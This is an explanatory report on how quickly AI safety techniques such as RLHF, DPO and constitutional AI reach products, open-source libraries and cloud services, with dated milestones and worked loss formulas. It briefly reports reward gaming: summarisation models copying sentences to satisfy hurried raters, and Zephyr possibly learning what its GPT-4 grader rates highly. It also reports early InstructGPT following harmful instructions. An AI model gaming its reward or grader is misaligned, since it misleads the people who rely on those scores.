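# How Fast AI Safety Techniques Move from Research Papers into Default Tools

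## What it means for a safety technique to be adopted

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI systems less likely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Most start as research papers, and they protect people only after someone builds them into software that people use. In January 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a method called constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic examples of what a set of written rules allows and forbids. By May, it was running them on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found that, as of April 2026, none used intent anchoring, a family of methods that check each step an AI agent takes against the user's original request.

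"Adopted" can mean that a technique is available to developers, that they use it, or that it runs without their having chosen it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for distinguishing use from availability. They point out that although 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, according to an often-repeated finding, most used it so rarely that it came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The distinction matters even more for safety techniques, because a filter that is on by default covers people who have never heard of it, while an optional one covers only the customers of developers who sought it out.

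Eight cases show how safety techniques are adopted: reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct preference optimization, low-rank adaptation, constitutional classifiers, open-source guardrails, cloud content filters, checks on hosted fine-tuning, and protections for models that anyone can download.

### Where a safety technique can go in

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that predicts what comes next in a text. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide model development into stages, and safety work can be done at nearly all of them.

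Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At this stage they can make the model safer by deleting material that contains dangerous knowledge. During pretraining, the training software then runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information and will continue almost any text it receives, including a request for a bomb recipe.

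Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it good answers to copy, or they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. When the reward is based on people's judgements about which answers are better, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes largely from post-training.

Developers use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, during post-training, but other organizations can also fine-tune a model much later. A hospital might train a finished model on its own records. It can use a managed service, where a provider runs the training for it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and change its parameters, the hospital can also run the training on its own machines. Either way, the extra training can weaken the refusals that the original developer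 built in.

Serving means running the finished model for users, at which point the model becomes one part of a larger system. ChatGPT, an example Bengio and colleagues use, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. This stage includes guardrails, which are software outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs and can block them.

| Point of entry | What a safety technique does there | Who has to install it |
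|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Removes dangerous text before training | The model's developer |
| Post-training | Trains the model towards better answers and refusals | The model's developer |
| Customer fine-tuning | Screens the customer's data or tests the model that results | The provider of the fine-tuning service |
| Serving | Checks inputs and outputs | The developer, the cloud provider or the company building the app |
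| Release of weights | Makes harmful retraining harder | The developer, before anyone downloads the model |

The last column has a lot to do with timing. A company can put a guardrail in front of a model already in service, but a new post-training method usually has to wait for the next model, and nobody can recall released copies of an open-weight model to add protections. Coverage can also depend on how people reach the model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that many of a consumer app's guardrails may be missing when another company uses the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The other company is then responsible for safety.

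### Five milestones and the lag to each

Five dated events mark the path from paper to everyday use, and they are the same for all eight cases.

1. First paper: the technique's inventors put a public description of it online.
2. First product: a developer releases a model or product that uses the technique, and says so.
3. Library: a widely used open-source library contains a working version, so that other developers can run the technique without rebuilding it from the paper.
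4. Cloud: a major cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, offers it inside a managed service.
5. Default: the technique applies unless the user changes a setting. Training methods often have no setting to change, and they count as default when anyone who takes the standard model or the standard recipe gets them without asking.

The adoption lag for a milestone is the number of months between the first paper and that milestone:

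lag(milestone) = date of milestone − date of first paper

A technique therefore has up to four lags rather than a single "time to adoption". The milestones can also occur out of order, so a lag can be negative. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) dated when new reinforcement learning methods appeared in open-source training software and found that code for one of them, REINFORCE++, appeared 55 days before its paper. A company that invents a technique for its own product may also ship it before publishing.

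Medical research shows that delays are hard to compare when the milestones aren't fixed in advance. People often say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that they could compare, because the researchers had measured between different points. Three groups had arrived at 17 years while measuring different parts of the process. One of those groups had added up results from separate studies, including one that gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Including that full range in the sum gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

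In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) cut nearly 200 candidate markers to 11, keeping those that had a clear date, mattered for understanding the delay, and could be found in generally available information. By those standards, inclusion in a library is a good milestone because public code repositories keep a dated history of every change. First use in a product is the weakest of the five milestones because its date is available only if a company chooses to reveal it.

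The library milestone is also imperfect because libraries have different standards for adding methods. Pan notes that scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, has a rule of thumb that a new algorithm should have been published for three years and have 200 citations before it is considered. The reinforcement learning frameworks Pan studied have no such waiting period, and they typically added the methods they accepted about a month after the paper appeared.

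### An invented example

Suppose a university group publishes a filter called Lantern, and its history runs like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The paper goes online |
| March 2024 | A company starts running Lantern on its chatbot and tells nobody |
| June 2024 | An open-source library adds a smaller, faster Lantern |
| September 2024 | A cloud provider offers Lantern in preview |
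| November 2024 | The company mentions Lantern in a report on its new model |
| March 2025 | The cloud provider moves Lantern to general availability |
| December 2026 | Lantern is still not on by default anywhere |

Lantern's cloud lag is 8 months if measured to preview and 14 months if measured to general availability. Preview means that customers can try a feature, and general availability means that the provider supports it for production. Google Cloud intends its previews only for test environments unless it says otherwise, and says they last about six months on average. Six months is a large part of the wait for a technique that reaches the cloud within about a year, so it makes sense to record both dates.

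The product lag appears to be 10 months from the public record but is actually 2 months. Outsiders can see only the 10-month figure, which is an upper limit on the true lag. In practice, disclosure is patchy enough for this difference to matter. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had signed up to report on how they manage AI risk. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their written controls matched what happened in the world. The lack of any public mention of a safeguard is therefore poor evidence that a company doesn't have one, and a description in a policy document is only modest evidence that the safeguard works.

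Download counts do not show how many people use a technique. If the library's version of Lantern gets 400,000 downloads in a month, most of those could come from a few hundred companies whose test servers download a fresh copy on every run. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, explains that PyPI, the main public store of Python software, does not display download counts because they are "highly inaccurate". Saved copies on a user's machine lower the count, mirror sites can raise or lower it, and some people run scripts to inflate it. A sample query in the guide returns more than 26 million downloads in 30 days for pytest, a tool for testing code. Downloads can still show that interest is growing.

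Lantern also changed between the paper and the library, which uses a smaller filter. If that filter misses half of what the original caught, it is doubtful that the published technique reached the library in June 2024 at all. Pan found milder cases. One method, clip-higher, has a different option name in each of four frameworks, and 3 of the 13 technical reports on large open-weight models that Pan read described a variant of a known method under a new name. No mechanical test can settle whether two things are the same technique, so somebody has to decide. The most useful record gives the date of the version that shipped and how it differs from the paper.

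Lantern has not become a default after 35 months, so we know only that its lag is longer than that. Recording the lag as 35 months would be wrong, and so would leaving Lantern out. The problem is worse for newer techniques, which have had less time to be adopted. In Pan's data, 31 of 769 papers from 2025 had reached a framework by October 2026, against 6 of 829 from the first half of 2026, and much of that difference could be due to age. The zero for intent anchoring is ambiguous for the same reason. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that companies have found human approval more dependable than automatic checking. They may be right, but the papers on intent anchoring were recent, and a count taken on one date cannot show whether industry has rejected a method or has yet to take it up.

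Finally, suppose nine other groups had published filters in the same month as Lantern and nobody had picked them up. A history of Lantern alone would show that a filter takes ten months to reach a product, but most of the ten filters would still not have reached one. Real data can be just as lopsided. Among the recent methods that Pan could date exactly, the median time from paper to framework was 30 days, but only 37 of 1,598 papers with a general training method got in. Most of the eight cases are also techniques with some reputation, so their lags are a better guide to successful techniques than to safety research at large.

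Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is among the eight even though it is not a safety technique. Developers want it because it makes fine-tuning cheaper by training only a small set of added weights. It passes through the same kinds of libraries and cloud services as the safety methods, so its lags show roughly how fast a technique can move through them when the person installing it also benefits. Where a safety technique took much longer than LoRA to reach the same libraries and services, those channels probably did not cause the delay. This is only one comparison, but without it there would be no baseline for calling a lag long or short.

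### What researchers have measured so far

Studies of safety research are easier to find than studies of where that research is used. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five large AI companies and six US universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They then searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk settings and problems after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. About 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, and they found "little to no published research" on how widely or how well developers put guardrails in place.

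A keyword search of abstracts will miss some relevant work. More importantly, Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its safeguards. These are among the most likely places for a company to say which safety techniques it uses. The study's result covers only the research literature, and the public evidence on deployment is somewhat broader.

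*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) measured how long research took to reach code repositories and patents. It followed 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability. Roughly half had a link to a code repository, and 97 had a citation in a US patent. On average the papers took about a year to reach a repository and more than eight years to reach a patent. But the study counted any code on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that an index of papers had linked to the work, and it measured the time to that code's first star or fork. A first star or fork shows roughly that one outside person has noticed the code, which is far short of inclusion in a common library.

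*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of studies on how practitioners interpret, carry out and sustain responsible AI work inside companies. Because it focuses on practice within organisations, the review is more likely to help explain why a company is slow to adopt a technique than to show how many months adoption takes.

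Pan comes closest to measuring the lag from paper to tool, though for methods that improve reinforcement learning in general, with safety at most a side effect. Pan compared the full code histories of seven open-source frameworks with papers from January 2025 to June 2026. The number of new papers per quarter grew from 72 to 386 over five quarters, but the number that reached a framework within 180 days stayed between 5 and 7. Only one of the 37 methods that reached a framework is on by default. Pan notes that "inclusion is not use", since the code shows what a framework offers, not who uses it. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for safety techniques, so their lags have to be pieced together one technique at a time from papers, release notes and product documentation.

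## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: slow, then universal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. This works well for games that keep score, but nobody has a formula for scoring how helpful an answer is, and paying people to score every practice attempt would cost far too much. In RLHF, people judge a small sample of attempts, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences and scores the rest.

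Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version of RLHF in June 2017. OpenAI made a model trained on human feedback the default in its commercial service 55 months later, and ChatGPT brought the full method to the public ten months after that. Within a year of ChatGPT's launch, hobbyists could run RLHF on one consumer graphics card, and Google was offering to run it for customers.

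### How the method works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

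*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step version for language models. The resulting model was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions.

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers fine-tune the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each prompt, contractors rank them, and the developers fit a reward model to the rankings.
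3. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to raise the scores.

In step 2, the reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. For each pair in which a contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap in reward into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, the prediction is that people will pick each of them half the time. If the first leads by 2, the prediction is that 88% will pick it. The loss is then 0.13 if the contractor did pick the first answer and 2.13 if not, so confident mistakes cost the most. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who will win. Ranking several answers at once also saves work: Ouyang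 and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers per prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs.

In step 3, the algorithm adjusts the model, π, to make the following quantity as large as possible on average, over many prompts and the model's own answers:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here ρ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from it. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was under ρ, the penalty is 2.3β. Without the penalty, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model scores highly, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the samples that people compared. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason for the penalty. Another is that it keeps the text coherent when the reward covers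 only its style.

The usual algorithm for step 3 was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. PPO is awkward to run because developers have to manage the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and usually a fourth model that estimates future reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) called RLHF "complex and often unstable" and proposed a simpler alternative, DPO.

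### From video clips to ChatGPT

June 2017 is a slightly arbitrary starting point, because Christiano and colleagues cite experiments with human feedback from as early as 2009 and describe their main contribution as scaling the idea up to deep learning. But OpenAI's later work built on their version.

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language models, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After training on only 5,000 human comparisons, the model could continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate and some contractors checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. The researchers agreed with the contractors on the best of four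 summaries only 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

By 2020, the results on summaries were much better. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people rated a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of news articles above human-written reference summaries, after an adjustment for length.

The first product to use RLHF is hard to date. OpenAI put early InstructGPT models on its API in January 2021, but it had trained them only on demonstrations, the first step of RLHF. On 27 January 2022 it made newer InstructGPT models the default. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. A footnote adds that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in the paper. Many outside researchers missed this and took the models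 for examples of RLHF.

According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, davinci-002 learned by imitating human-written answers and its own highly rated outputs. OpenAI trained its successor, davinci-003, with true RLHF, using PPO against a reward model. Davinci-003 came out in late November 2022, just before ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with PPO. Human ratings therefore shaped OpenAI's default model from January 2022, but through a simpler relative of the published technique. Reinforcement learning on those ratings reached customers only ten months later.

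### Why InstructGPT changed the commercial case

Before InstructGPT, getting a useful answer from GPT-3 took some skill. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example of asking it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue. InstructGPT explained that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

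Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare answers from InstructGPT and GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when the researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples to get it to follow instructions. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

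The result mattered commercially because the cost of running a model grows roughly in line with its size. A company that could satisfy customers with a model a hundredth as large could save most of its computing bill, or it could keep the large model and sell something much better. The training also took little computing power. Reinforcement learning on the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a quadrillion calculations per second. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, investing more in alignment was a better use of money than a larger model.

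The comparison measured only which answers people liked, mainly on open-ended writing and brainstorming, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model still has far less knowledge than GPT-3. OpenAI said that the training "unlocks" abilities the model already had. Part of the gain came from the demonstrations in step 1, which involved no reinforcement learning, and this helps explain why OpenAI could ship a simpler method first.

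RLHF also made the models do worse on some academic tests, an effect the researchers called an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing some of the original pretraining text into step 3. They did this with adoption in mind, warning that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

### How a default forms in open source

Code for RLHF existed long before most people outside OpenAI could use it. Ziegler and colleagues released theirs in 2019, but it worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, much smaller than the one in their main experiments. TRL, now the main open-source library for post-training, dates from 2020. Its maintainers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools, published an introduction to RLHF in December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's launch. In March 2023 they published a guide to training 20-billion-parameter models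 on a single consumer graphics card.

Published results were also hard to reproduce. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the scaling behaviour in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work with an open pipeline, more than three years later. It lists over 20 implementation details that matter for reproducing that behaviour. A team working from the equations alone would have had to rediscover many of them, which probably slowed adoption more than lack of interest did.

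TRL has since become something close to shared infrastructure. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) dates the library's first code to more than six years before version 1.0, which came out on 31 March 2026. By then, TRL covered over 75 post-training methods and had 3 million downloads a month. Other popular tools, including Unsloth and Axolotl, had built directly on it, so a change to TRL's defaults immediately changed theirs. The maintainers hadn't planned this and, by their own account, discovered that other projects already depended on TRL.

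GitHub stars and downloads can rank tools very differently. In the maintainers' own comparison, LLaMA-Factory, another training tool, had 69,000 stars to TRL's 17,800, but under 1% of TRL's downloads. LLaMA-Factory also relies on TRL for some of its methods, so some of its users use TRL without knowing it.

TRL has no single default training method, since users choose one by name. The nearest thing is its division into stable and experimental tiers. Hugging Face promises that updates to stable methods won't break users' code without warning, while experimental methods can change or disappear in any release. It decides which experimental methods to promote by weighing how much people use them against how much work they take to maintain. Safety is not one of the criteria. A less popular method can still be promoted if the maintainers find a way to make it easy to maintain.

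As of June 2026, the documentation for Hugging Face's *TRL* lists PPO, the algorithm behind the original RLHF, as experimental, and DPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, as stable. A method's status can change. KTO, which learns from simple good-or-bad labels, was experimental in June, but by August Hugging Face's introductory examples imported it from the main package. Those examples don't include PPO.

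Open-source developers have not abandoned RLHF. The stable tier still has a trainer for reward models and another, RLOO, that can run reinforcement learning against them without the separate value model that PPO needs. The general approach has outlasted PPO, the algorithm that made it famous, but it now competes with methods that need no reward model or that replace it with automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

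### Google's managed service

Google announced RLHF for Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building with AI models, in May 2023. In June, Google Cloud described itself as the first enterprise machine-learning platform to provide it. But Google Cloud's *release notes archive* dates the preview, which let customers use RLHF to tune a version of Google's PaLM 2 model called text-bison, to 29 August. Also in August, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI extends enterprise-ready generative AI development with new models, tooling* claimed that no other cloud provider supported both RLHF and adapter tuning, a cheaper form of fine-tuning, for Meta's Llama 2.

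Vertex AI's RLHF service appealed to customers because Google handled the engineering. *RLHF Tuning with Vertex AI* (Huizenga and Wang, 2024) describes a ready-made pipeline that ran the reward modelling and reinforcement learning across many specialised chips. It reports a trial by Recruit Group, a Japanese recruitment company, in which human resources experts judged AI-written CVs. The share that met the company's standard was 70% for the original model, 76% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87% after RLHF.

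Even so, the service did not last in that form. Neither the archive nor Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* lists a move to general availability in 2023 or 2024, and Google Cloud set 9 April 2025 as the date for discontinuing PaLM. Customers had at most 19 months to use RLHF on PaLM, the model the service launched with. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes the current replacement, a preference optimization algorithm that customers can apply to Gemini after ordinary fine-tuning. A managed training method can disappear when the provider retires the model it depends on, so the date it first became available is weak evidence that customers can still use it.

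### Constitutional AI

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and people have to read harmful answers to make them. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF in which a model does much of this work. *InstructGPT*, an online teaching page from GenAI Systems Lab, describes the method as replacing human labels with "AI self-critique guided by written principles".

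Constitutional AI has two stages. First, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in light of a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF. In the original work, Anthropic used AI feedback for harmlessness and kept human feedback for helpfulness. Constitutional AI changes the model itself, whereas the later constitutional classifiers are filters around it.

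Reinforcement learning from AI feedback spread much faster than RLHF had. Anthropic released Claude, which it trained with the method, in March 2023, three months after publishing the paper. By May 2024, 17 months after the paper, Google Cloud had a preview pipeline for the method alongside its RLHF pipeline. One would expect a short lag because Anthropic had its own product to use the method in, and most of the machinery already existed. Only the source of the labels had to change.

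### Did RLHF spread as a safety technique?

People who see RLHF as a safety success can point to its origins and its effects. Christiano and colleagues presented it partly as a response to worries that AI systems would pursue goals different from ours. Ouyang and colleagues saw it as a building block for aligning systems more capable than people, and they worked to lower the alignment tax so that companies would have no reason to prefer unaligned models. InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. Developers later used the same kind of training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, which protects everyone who uses the standard model. On this view, RLHF got into products because it was useful, and that shouldn't count against it as a safety technique.

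The other side can point to the first models' behavior. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request might be harmful. The resulting models usually followed harmful instructions. InstructGPT was about 25% less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, no better without that request, and much more toxic when asked to be toxic. It did no better on tests of bias. OpenAI acknowledged that models that follow instructions better might be easier to misuse.

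Google's marketing also fits this account. Google Cloud introduced RLHF under a heading about developing models "responsibly", but then discussed what makes an output good for the user. Huizenga and Wang list four benefits of the service, with performance first and safety last.

The timing suggests that RLHF spread because it was useful. The safety argument was available in 2017, but RLHF did not reach a product for more than four years, even though its inventors worked at a company that later sold AI models. It reached one after OpenAI had a base model worth improving, from 2020, and then evidence that customers preferred the improved version. This doesn't diminish the safety benefits, but it makes RLHF a poor precedent for techniques that only block harmful uses, because paying customers have much less reason to want them.

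### The five milestones

How long RLHF took to be adopted depends on the starting date. Language models good enough to benefit from it barely existed in June 2017, so the table also counts from September 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2. Two milestones have two dates each because the earlier event only loosely meets the definition. TRL was a little-known research project when it began, and OpenAI's default models of January 2022 learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning.

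| Milestone | Date and event | Lag from June 2017 | Lag from September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | June 2017: Christiano and colleagues | 0 months | – |
| First product | January 2022: InstructGPT models on OpenAI's API, by a simpler method | 55 months | 28 months |
| | November 2022: davinci-003 and ChatGPT, with full RLHF | 65 months | 38 months |
| Library | By March 2020: first commit to TRL | At most 33 months | At most 6 months |
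| | March 2023: TRL guide for 20-billion-parameter models | 69 months | 42 months |
| Cloud | August 2023: preview on Google's Vertex AI, with no general availability listed in 2023 or 2024 | 74 months | 47 months |
| Default | Same dates as first product, since users got the trained model without asking | 55 or 65 months | 28 or 38 months |

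## Direct preference optimization: a cheaper method that spread faster

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on the same kind of data as RLHF, pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, but it needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Researchers at Stanford University published it in May 2023. Within three months anyone could run it with TRL, and within a year Meta had used it on Llama 3, its main family of open-weight models. The cloud providers were slower. OpenAI and Microsoft began offering DPO to customers in December 2024, followed by Amazon in July 2025 and Google around October 2025.

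### How the reward model drops out

The derivation starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model ρ:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

*Direct Preference Optimization* builds on the known result that this maximisation problem has an exact solution. For any reward, the best model is

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

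The best model's probability for each answer is the old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula had been little help in training.

The useful step is to run the formula backwards. If each reward implies a best model, then each model implies a reward for which it would be the best:

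r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but RLHF predicts people's choices from the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model gives the DPO loss, with y₁ as the preferred answer and y₂ as the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / ρ(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / ρ(y₂ | x) ) )

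Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the log-ratio to +2 for the preferred answer, making it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and to −1 for the rejected answer, making it about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. σ(0.3) is about 0.57, so the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, when π and ρ were identical and both log-ratios were zero. If the log-ratios were instead −1 for the preferred answer and +2 for the rejected one, the loss would be 0.85. Training also pushes harder on pairs the model ranks wrongly. The Stanford researchers found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

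The example also shows how β limits the model's drift from the reference model. With β at 0.5, the same two log-ratios give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of only 0.20, so moving further would reduce the loss only slightly. A low β allows more drift. *Announcing Public Preview of Direct Preference Optimization Capabilities with Azure OpenAI Service* (Muralidharan, 2024) gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range.

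### What developers no longer have to run

DPO drops two of PPO's usual four models, the reward model and the one that estimates future reward. It keeps the model in training and a frozen copy of that model from before training. At each step, the software takes two existing answers, calculates how likely each is under both models, and adjusts the weights, so the model in training doesn't have to write new answers as it learns. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to supervised learning, the ordinary kind of training that developers already knew how to run.

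DPO still requires someone to produce the comparisons, and the model usually has to be trained to imitate good answers first. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) tried going straight from a base model to DPO and found that the model failed to learn from the feedback at all. Cloud providers give similar advice. Google Cloud, for example, strongly recommends one or two passes of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before preference tuning.

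### From the paper to Llama 3

Version 0.5.0 of TRL included a DPO trainer. Its release notes, reproduced by PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages, describe the trainer as a way to train on preferences without a reward model. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, was using the trainer in its tutorial *RLHF and alternatives* (2023) by 30 August that year, so DPO took at most three months to get from the paper into the library.

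Hugging Face released Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, two months later. Several contributors to that TRL release also co-authored Zephyr, including Kashif Rasul, who wrote the DPO trainer. DPO spread quickly largely because the people who needed the tool had built it themselves.

Zephyr was also very cheap to make. The team fine-tuned an existing open model, Mistral 7B, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. For the comparisons, they used a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had scored. They treated the top-scoring answer as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. No human labelled anything for the project, and training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 data-centre chips.

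Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times Zephyr's size that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. Llama 2 Chat was slightly ahead on a second test, AlpacaEval, and Tunstall and colleagues say that Zephyr was much worse than proprietary models at maths and coding. GPT-4 had rated the training answers and also graded both tests, so part of the improvement may come from Zephyr learning to give the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly. Even so, a small team that had the data could now make a competitive chat model in an afternoon.

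Other models soon used DPO too. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) introduced the Tulu 2 models in November and reported that DPO training was stable. Phan, in *Post fine-tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, lists Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from Mistral, and Llama 3 among the well-known models that used it. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, 11 months after the DPO paper. Alongside DPO, Meta still used the older methods of PPO and rejection sampling, which generates several answers and trains on the best.

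### Why the clouds took longer

| Provider | First managed offer | Months after the paper | First models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 19 | GPT-4o |
| Microsoft Azure | 17 December 2024, in preview | 19 | GPT-4o |
| Amazon SageMaker AI | 16 July 2025 | 26 | Nova Micro, Lite and Pro |
| Google Vertex AI | About October 2025 | 29 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite |

The date for Google is an estimate. Google Cloud's release notes have no entry for the launch, and the forum post *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* is undated. But *pypi google-genai 1.47.0* (2025), a release listing for the Python package that developers use to call Google's models, shows that the package added support for preference tuning on 29 October 2025. The tuning service could have opened a little earlier or later.

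OpenAI (2024) and Microsoft each charged the same price per unit of text for DPO as for supervised fine-tuning, so the cost of running DPO does not explain the wait.

A better explanation is that a provider can offer a new training method only on models that it already lets customers fine-tune. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, fine-tuning for GPT-4o entered public preview on Azure in August 2024, and DPO followed four months later. The same thing seems to have happened at Google, which added supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2025 and preference tuning around October. This explanation is incomplete, because Azure customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 well before GPT-4o, and Microsoft could have offered DPO on that model. Demand probably mattered too. Microsoft tells most customers to start with supervised fine-tuning because it covers the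 widest range of uses, which makes a second method less urgent.

A managed service also requires work that an open-source library can leave to its users, such as data formats, billing, capacity and support. OpenAI tested DPO with selected partners before launching it. Even after a launch, access can be incomplete. In February 2025, MR (2025), an Azure customer, asked on Microsoft's forum how to start a DPO job from code, because the option was available in the web portal but not in the programming interface MR was using.

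Customers who were happy with an open-weight model could use DPO before managed services offered it. HKU SPACE's *Align Meta Llama 3 to human preferences with DPO*, a repost of an Amazon tutorial, shows them how to rent Amazon's machines and run TRL's DPO trainer on Llama 3. Later services managed the machines for them. In December 2025, AWS's *New serverless model customization capability in Amazon SageMaker AI* announced one such service for Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight models, as well as Amazon's own Nova.

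DPO reached a cloud service 19 months after its paper, compared with 74 months for RLHF. But most of RLHF's delay came before anyone had a language model good enough to sell. Measured from a convincing demonstration of each method, DPO took longer, even though it is simpler. Google offered RLHF in preview nine months after ChatGPT, while Azure offered DPO 14 months after Zephyr. Providers may have felt less pressure to add a second way of doing something they could already sell.

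### What customers were offered

DPO trains a model towards whichever responses are labelled "preferred", so whether it works as a safety technique depends on the data. Pairs that rank a refusal to help with a bomb above a recipe train the model for safety, while pairs that rank a warm email above a stiff one train it for writing style. The best public clue to which data people used is what the providers suggested.

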